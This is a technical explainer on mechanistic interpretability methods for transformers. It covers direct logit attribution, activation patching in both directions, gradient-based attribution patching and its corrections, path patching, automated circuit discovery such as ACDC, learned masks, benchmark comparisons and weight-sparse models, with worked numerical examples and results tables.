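**Cancellation.** Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer transformer. Six heads two layers later wrote roughly the opposite of its output and removed about 91% of it. Direct attribution still gave the first-layer head a large term, which they showed could be meaningless. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its term hardly changed when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so the push towards "bottom" did not depend on what the text was about.

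Breaking down the difference in probe score between a clean and a corrupted prompt would have exposed this, because a term that is the same for both prompts cancels out. The ratio (h · o) / (o · o) measures how much of a head's output o remains in the stream h at a later layer. In this model the ratio was about 1 just after the head wrote, and 0.12 after the other heads had erased most of its output.

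A head can attend strongly to a token and write nothing relevant. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the text mentions only that Yuki lives near a landmark. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds about 0 to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

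One study ranked attention heads by how much more they contributed to the right answer from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0. Ablating the top 50 from an otherwise identical ranking based only on attention weights reduced it to 0.148. But the two rankings did about equally well on two of the six models, and on Gemma-3-27B, ablating the heads ranked highest by attention did more damage. An attention pattern is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but a head's output and the effect of ablating it are better evidence.

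### Following a score through the MLP layers

If we hold the attention weights fixed, a head's output is linear in the vectors it reads, so we can trace its term further back. We can't do the same through an MLP layer because its function is non-linear. One workaround is to use a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

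In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a method called Concept-Targeted Attribution, which replaces the MLP layers with transcoder features. It fixes the attention weights, normalisation and feature activations at their values for one prompt, so that each feature affects the probe score through linear paths. It then sums the effects along these paths and keeps the features that account for 80% of the total.

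Their probes were differences of class means, read at the last token. For each prompt they traced both the probe score and the logit of the predicted next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. The table gives the average probe score after each removal, with the share of prompts whose predicted next token changed in brackets:

| Model | Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features |
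|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) |
| | Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) |
| | Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) |
| | Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| | Sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) |
| | Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) |
| | Truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

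Removing probe-only features usually weakened the concept score without changing the next token, while removing output-only features nearly always changed the token but barely affected the score. The Llama sentiment result is odd because Palit and colleagues describe it as a reduction in magnitude, but the score went from −0.47 to 2.40, changing sign and ending about five times as far from zero.

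The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe score by only 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of prompts. Removing the features that both graphs shared lowered the score by 93% and changed the token in 67% of prompts, so the score depended largely on features that also contributed to the output. In Llama, removing the truthfulness probe's features had no measurable effect, but the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the traced layer, barely better than guessing, so there was little to trace.

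Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate circuits. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the next token usually wasn't a statement about the concept. A model can continue a film review without stating whether the review is positive. If the prompt had asked for the sentiment, the two graphs might have overlapped much more. Their feature selection also makes some separation likely, because they built the output-only sets from features that supported the predicted token but did not appear in the probe's graph.

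Even so, the results show that the circuit for a probe score may differ from the circuit for the behaviour. Someone who traces only the toxicity score in Gemma could find about 190 features that strongly affect the score, remove them all, and see no change in the predicted token. Splitting both the probe score and the logit difference on the same matched prompts is therefore useful. A head with a large term in both is a good first candidate for an intervention. A head with a large term only in the probe score may still affect the answer through later parts, but an intervention needs to show that it affects the output before anyone includes it in the behaviour's circuit.

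## Swapping activations between runs to find the parts that matter

Splitting a score by part produces candidates for a circuit, and activation patching tests them by copying activations between runs on matched prompts.

### The three runs and the normalised score

Zhang and Nanda describe the basic procedure as three runs. Take the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary", and the corrupted prompt "John and Mary … Mary", with the answer "John":

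1. **Clean run.** Run the network on the clean prompt, save the activations of every part to be tested, and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the corrupted prompt and record the same difference, which should now be negative.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one. All later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.

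The analyst repeats the third run for each part and converts the results to a normalised score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A part that pushes the output away from the right answer gets a negative score, and scores can exceed 1. The scores of different parts don't have to add up to 1. For example, if one head acts only through a later head, both can score 0.5 for closing the same half of the gap.

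The score is unstable when the two runs barely differ. Suppose a patch recovers 3 out of a gap of 6 on one prompt pair, and 0.4 on another pair whose gap is 0.2. The scores are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing the total recovered by the total gap gives a fairer summary, 3.4 / 6.2 = 0.55.

### Restoring the answer and breaking it

Copying clean values into the corrupted run, as above, is known as denoising. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run, and its score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can disagree completely. Suppose the network answers correctly if two parts, A and B, both have their clean values, or alternatively if at least one of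 them does:

| The right answer needs | Score for restoring A alone | Score for corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Either A or B | 1 | 0 |

A late part can be sufficient without being the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's effect. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the last position gives a score of 1 for any circuit.

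*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a part "the" mechanism after a successful patch, because other parts might change the output just as well. It supports patching in both directions as a practical check.

Recent papers still describe the two directions in these terms, including Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two measurements differ. Let Y(rest, part) be the logit difference when the rest of the network runs on one prompt and the part has its value from either prompt:

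denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction between the part and everything else. It is zero when the part's contribution simply adds to the rest. In the table above, the interaction for A is +1 when the answer needs both parts and −1 when either part is enough.

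The interaction can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, raised the logit difference by 2.575, which ranked it first by denoising. Corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth by noising.

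Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one that high. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone had almost no effect. Anyone who patches in only one direction will therefore miss certain kinds of heads.

These results also show a limit of the earlier advice to think in terms of AND and OR. Heads with quite different roles had interactions of the same sign, so the sign can help us choose what to test next, but we can't tell from it how the heads are arranged.

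How well the two directions agree depends on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 on a task where one word changed between singular and plural, 0.919 when the indirect-object names swapped roles, and 0.509 with three unrelated names. Close agreement doesn't guarantee that either direction finds every part that matters. With swapped names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that it ranked second with unrelated names.

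Practising on compiled networks does little to reveal this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any part in 99 of 129 Tracr programs.

### Choices that change the result

**How to corrupt the input.** Besides disturbing the copying heads' attention, random noise can change where a behaviour seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL completes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they added noise to the landmark's embeddings, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as when they replaced the landmark with another. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, noise also made a helpful head, L0H10, look harmful.

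Replacing tokens where possible still looks like good advice. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring, which helps narrow down what each part tracks, and varying the prompt widely when confirming a finished circuit.

The way a patch's effect is measured can change which token seems to matter. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that patching at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of patching at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times the effect when they measured the logit difference. The measure can also be something inside the network, such as a head's attention to one token or an activation's coordinate along a probe's direction. Patching then finds the parts that produce that quantity, which may differ from the parts that produce the answer.

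**One layer or several.** Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once, because single layers often have weak effects. Zhang and Nanda found that joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching those layers separately. The layers may work together, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information from passing between them. A joint peak measures the effect of the whole group, so Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

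Patching usually works best when it starts with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moves to individual heads, MLP layers and neurons where the effect is large. For a 12-layer model and a 15-token prompt, the first pass takes 180 patched runs.

Adding up a part's effects over positions can hide it, because positive and negative effects cancel. A part that scores +1.0 at one position and −0.9 at another has a total of only 0.1. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this for estimated effects of connections in GPT-2 small. When they let scores cancel across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. To handle prompts of different lengths, they label stretches of text by role, so "War" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject of "The …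 lasted from" even if their token counts differ.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately at 15 positions takes 2,160 runs for each prompt pair. That is manageable, but a larger model can have tens of thousands of neurons in each layer. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches from one gradient calculation.

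Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one part's activation a, with everything else determined by the prompt. A patch changes a by δ. For a small change, calculus gives

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + g · δ

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of M with respect to each number in a. The estimated effect is therefore g · δ. If g = (0.5, −1) and δ = (2, 0.4), it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives g for every part at once, and the clean and corrupted runs supply every δ. The gradient has to come from the run that would receive the patch.

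The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the old and new activation values. Suppose the output is max(0, a − 1), and the patch moves a from 0 to 3. The true change is 2 − 0 = 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0. If the patch instead moves a from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 1 × (−3) = −3, while the true change is −2.

Averaging the gradient along the path, a method called integrated gradients, fixes this. The slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 = 2. The result is exact because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, the method estimates the average by sampling the slope at a few points. With five equal steps, the midpoints 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 have slopes of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. With ten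 steps, the estimate is 2.1.

Matching the effect of patching one part alone requires a separate path for each part, with the others free to respond as they would in the real patch. With ten points on each path, 144 heads require 1,440 gradient calculations, which is far more work than 144 exact patches. A faster version moves all the activations together, so one set of calculations serves every part. But the gradients then also reflect changes in the other parts, so the result may differ from the effect of patching one part alone.

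### Diagnosing and correcting the estimates

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched part. The next term of the approximation is

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the slope changes. Earlier corrections had considered only the curve of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large, and almost uncorrelated with the local curvature. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

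Their method adds the second-order term to the estimate. It never has to build H. It computes g, takes the dot product g · δ, and differentiates that number again to get Hδ. For large changes, they split the patch into several equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each one. Three simple functions show when this helps:

| Output and change in a | True change | First-order | With second-order term | Five corrected steps |
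|---|---|---|---|---|
| a², from 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| max(0, a − 1), from 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 / (1 + a), from 0 to 3 | −0.75 | −3 | 6 | −0.58 |

The second-order term can't account for a bend further along the path, as in the second row. In the third row, the correction overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang saw both improvement and overshooting in language models. The table shows the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

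| Model and task | First-order | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Path average, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, greater than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

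An exact path average would have no error. So on factual recall, either ten points were far too few to approximate it, or something other than curvature made the estimates differ from the results of the real patches.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For a², the score is 4 / 4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth.

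The score uses the same second-order term as the correction, and this term has to be calculated separately for each part because each has its own δ. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so for a small model it is simpler and more accurate to patch the doubtful heads than to correct their estimates.

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched parts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of many parts have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method patches a sample of parts with small, medium and large estimates, then adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. If three exact patches show errors of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, it adds 0.05, so the extreme error of 0.30 has little influence. The remaining exact patches go to the parts with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave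 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact patches on the parts with the largest estimates.

Errors for a given part also tend to be similar across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used corrections learned from earlier prompts to cut the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. They estimate that the work saved makes up for the work of learning the corrections within a few thousand prompts, so the method suits large surveys better than the study of one small circuit.

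### What patching one part at a time cannot detect

Even exact patches leave some questions open if the analyst changes only one part at a time. Suppose head A feeds head B. We can describe their outputs by single numbers a and b, with b = a in normal operation and a = b = 1 in the clean run. Patching A moves both numbers together, because B recomputes, while patching B changes b and leaves a at 1. Now compare two possible mechanisms for the output:

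- y = a + b
- y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − a)

The extra term is zero whenever a = 1 or b = a, so we can't distinguish these mechanisms by patching one part at a time. But if we set a = 3 and b = 0 together, the first mechanism predicts 3 and the second predicts −3.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how many such terms single-part patches can miss. A polynomial in a and b with terms up to the third degree has ten coefficients. If B's output is a straight-line function of A's, single-part patches can fix only seven combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five parts, there are 56 coefficients and single-part patches fix only 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

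If A's output reaches B through a normalisation, only terms of the fifth degree or higher can go undetected in the idealised two-part case, and if it goes through a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term can.

In 185 runs on real networks (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), single-part patches reached states scattered enough that no term up to the third degree was completely hidden. But the evidence from these patches was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction term that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single-part patches.

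To test for an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues compare four outputs. Let u be a new output for A, v a new output for B, and 0 the clean output of either:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Measuring Y(u, 0) requires holding B at its clean output while changing A, which ordinary patching doesn't do. In the example with a = 3 and b = 0, T is 3 − 4 − 1 + 2 = 0 for the first mechanism and −3 − 0 − 1 + 2 = −2 for the second.

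They applied the test to two groups of heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the copying heads and the S-Inhibition heads, which make the copying heads attend less to the repeated name. Across 31 usable runs on three prompts, the typical size of T in the median run was 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect, though the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates.

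The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They also set the copying head's output by hand, so the test doesn't cover how S-Inhibition heads normally act, which is by changing what the copying head attends to.

This result is consistent with the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9, which was measured between that head and the rest of the network. A head's effect can depend very little on any one other head and still depend strongly on all the others together.

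Joint patches can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that many kinds of intervention do this, and that the resulting state is sometimes harmless but sometimes activates a dormant pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to detect the harmful cases by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance of the edited activation from normal ones, an obvious warning sign, did worse than chance when the models had to choose between "he" and "she", with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

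A better test restricts later neurons to the ranges they have on normal prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that the simplest kind of false success is rare in these models, though the test could have missed other kinds.

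Kadu and colleagues end with a checklist for reporting patching experiments, which comes down to six instructions:

1. Decide which kinds of mechanism to consider, and how to summarise the activations, before using the outputs to adjust either choice. Say when each decision was made.
2. Record the internal states that the patches reached as well as the outputs, since the states determine which mechanisms the experiment can tell apart.
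3. Give the methods under comparison the same range of changes. With unequal ranges, joint patching seemed to constrain some interaction less than single-part patching did in 105 of the 185 runs. Equal ranges reduced this to nine.
4. Test any fitted model on joint patches that weren't used to fit it. A cubic model fitted to single-part patches missed the measured interactions by 7.45 logits, while simply predicting no interaction missed by 0.010.
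5. Before claiming that a part's effect stays the same when another part changes, run the four-output test. State in advance which changes it covers and how small T must be, measure the numerical noise, and report an unclear comparison as unresolved.
6. Treat results that share a prompt, a template or a source activation as related, and choose the unit of statistical analysis accordingly.

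## Searching for the connections between the parts

Patching produces a list of important parts, but different circuits can share the same list. Take two heads, A and B, whose outputs a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and compare two networks:

- **Chain.** B copies A's output, so b = a, and the logit difference is 2b.
- **Gate.** A and B each read the input separately, and the logit difference is 2ab.

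Corrupting either head alone lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0 in both networks, so this test can't distinguish them. Changing only what B receives from A distinguishes them directly, because it breaks the chain but has no effect on the gate.

### Path patching

The residual stream is a sum, so the input to each part contains a separate term for every earlier part. A connection is one earlier part's term in one later part's input. Path patching can therefore edit a single connection by replacing that term in one later part's input and leaving it unchanged in the inputs to all the others.

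Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the indirect-object circuit. To test the connection from a sender to a receiver, they:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again with every head fixed at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. Record what the receiver would now read.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

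This takes four forward passes, and each further connection takes two more because the saved outputs can be reused. MLP layers recompute in step 2, so a "direct" connection here includes effects that pass through MLP layers but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, had large direct effects in favour of the right name. The team then used those heads' queries as the receiver and found the four S-Inhibition heads. A head's queries, keys and values can each be the receiver, so the method also shows how one head influences another. For the induction heads, patching the keys led to two previous-token heads, while patching the queries had no significant effect, as the standard account of induction predicts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths through a network.

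### Removing connections one at a time

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, too many to test by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full network and go to the part nearest the output.
2. Replace one of its incoming connections with the corrupted value, and measure the KL divergence between the full network's output and the reduced network's.
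3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave that connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the part's other connections, then move back to the next part, until only the input is left.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

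The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. With τ = 0.01, ACDC could make 500 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.002, for a total rise of 1. Anyone reporting an ACDC circuit should therefore give its final divergence as well as τ.

If either of two connections is enough for the right answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed the result. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. On the indirect-object task, it found none of these heads when it used the logit difference, and it found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. On two compiled Tracr networks, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered the exact circuit at every threshold when it replaced them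 with zeros.

### Scoring every connection from gradients

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate used for patching parts to connections. The score for the connection from a sender u to a receiver v is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · g_v

where g_v is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to v's input. Suppose corrupting a head changes its output by (1, −0.5), and the gradients at two later heads are (−2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The estimated effects are −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 through the first later head and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 through the second.

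Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in a network (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). The analyst then chooses how many of the highest-scoring connections to keep. Some of these may lead into parts that have no remaining route to the output, so some implementations build the circuit backwards from the output instead.

The typical error is a low score where the gradient is close to zero. If two connections back each other up, both can score close to zero, and the search drops both. The integrated-gradients version reduces this problem, as it does for parts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, used five points along the path. With five points, moving the input embeddings between the two prompts takes about five forward and backward passes. Moving the activations one layer at a time takes about five for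 each layer, or about 60 for GPT-2 small.

Adding these scores over token positions can hide a connection, just as it can hide a part, so Haklay and colleagues' position-aware search scores each connection separately at each position. For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections become 480,000. ACDC would need 15 times as many runs, but the gradient method needs no extra passes because it already calculates a term for each position before adding them up. CircuitKIT includes a position-aware version, but Seth and colleagues have validated that version only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

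### Learning which connections to keep

A learned mask gives each connection an adjustable number m between 0 and 1, and replaces the signal it carries with

m × original signal + (1 − m) × corrupted signal

Gradient descent then minimises the KL divergence plus λ times the sum of all the m's. Dropping a connection lowers this total only if the divergence rises by less than λ. Afterwards, the analyst rounds each m to 0 or 1, which changes the network. For example, if the original signal is 4 and the corrupted signal is 1, m = 0.9 gives 3.7 during training and 4 after rounding. Small changes like this can add up over many connections.

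Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass, and a search may need hundreds or thousands of steps. But the search optimizes all the connections together, so it can in principle keep one of two backups where gradient scores would miss both. For the same reason, it can also find combinations that give the right answer only when the rest of the network is ablated. Conmy and colleagues tested the searches on control networks whose weights they had reset. Learned masks that replaced activations with zeros still improved performance, which suggests that this method can find circuits that don't exist.

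| Method | Approximate cost | What the analyst sets | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per connection | Largest rise in divergence per removal, τ | Keeps one of two backups, depending on order |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward | Number of connections to keep | Misses connections where the gradient is flat |
| Integrated gradients, moving inputs | Five forward passes, five backward | Number of connections to keep | Misses effects that depend on several connections |
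| Learned mask | One forward and one backward pass per training step | Penalty per connection, λ | Finds a combination that works only under ablation |

These costs are for one batch of prompts.

### Comparing the methods

Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on four tasks: indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on the tasks it performed well. A fifth network, trained by the InterpBench method, had a known circuit.

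For each circuit they calculated faithfulness:

f = (circuit's logit difference − fully ablated network's) / (full network's − fully ablated network's)

They did this for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarised the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that give the right answer strongly, including those that outperform the full network by leaving out parts that hurt performance. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it is smaller for circuits that match the full network. Suppose f is 0.5 for circuits with up to half the connections and 1.5 for larger ones. The performance ratio is then 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but the distance is 0.5 instead of 0.

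The table shows some of the distances, where 0 is best. The last column gives the AUROC for telling the known circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is best.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
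| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues rate integrated gradients on the inputs best overall, with the other gradient methods and the learned mask close behind. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. They suggest that it takes so much compute that they had to use too few examples, and that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Whole-part methods do badly partly because keeping a part counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. The comparison doesn't include ACDC.

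It is hard to tell from these scores how well a method finds circuits small enough for a person to study. A method would have a distance of only 0.015 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections (about 320 in GPT-2 small) and everything with 2% or more. The difference between 0.02 and 0.03 is therefore weak evidence about which method would find a readable circuit.

Three teams later submitted new methods to a shared task, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask, and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on the inputs. Another team recalculated each score on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Its distances were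 very low on most tasks, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where integrated gradients had scored 0.14. The third team scored whole paths from input to output, and got distances of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen on the indirect-object task. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times.

For a small network, a sensible approach is to rank the connections with integrated gradients and then test the top few hundred with exact patches.

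### Training networks with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. They started with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually allowing fewer nonzero weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

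They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task they learned a mask over the model's smallest units, such as individual neurons and single entries read from or written to the stream. They replaced the value of each masked unit with its average over the training data, and looked for the smallest set of unmasked units that kept the task loss at 0.15. They used averages instead of values from a corrupted prompt because, when both prompts share a variable name, swapping in the corrupted prompt's values would not reveal the units that copy it.

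The quote-closing circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to either kind of opening quote. Another activates positively for a double quote and negatively for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key to find the quote, and the second neuron's as its value to copy the quote's type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

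On average across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by counting connections, which favours sparse models because any two neighbouring units in a dense model are connected. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a comparable dense model.

The circuit for counting nested brackets passed a harder test, which was whether it could be used to predict when the complete model fails. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

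A later replication found serious problems with the pruning method. It used similar sparse models trained on simple English stories, and generally reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, even when it counted units instead of connections. It then tested a nonsense task, in which the model had to produce "is" after a man's name and an action, and "when" after a woman's name and an action. Pruning assembled a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the original model would not be expected to perform the task. The ordinary version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten units.

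Some units also changed roles after pruning. One was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that had focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the text after pruning. The circuit still worked because its remaining value units were close to zero on every token except the name.

The third test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning data always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits relied on the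 shortcut and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

Not all of these failures apply to the original circuits. The replication replaced masked units with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. The researcher who ran the replication thought in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful, even though choosing a pronoun would then have taken about 100 units. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which each ablated unit takes values from other inputs instead of its average.

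One suggested remedy is to hold the normalisation factors at their values in the full model. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Fixing the factors made the circuits much larger. It improved their answers on same-gender prompts in one model but made them worse in a smaller one. Another proposal is to ablate random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the units outside the circuit, which makes it harder for the search to rely on errors that happen to cancel.

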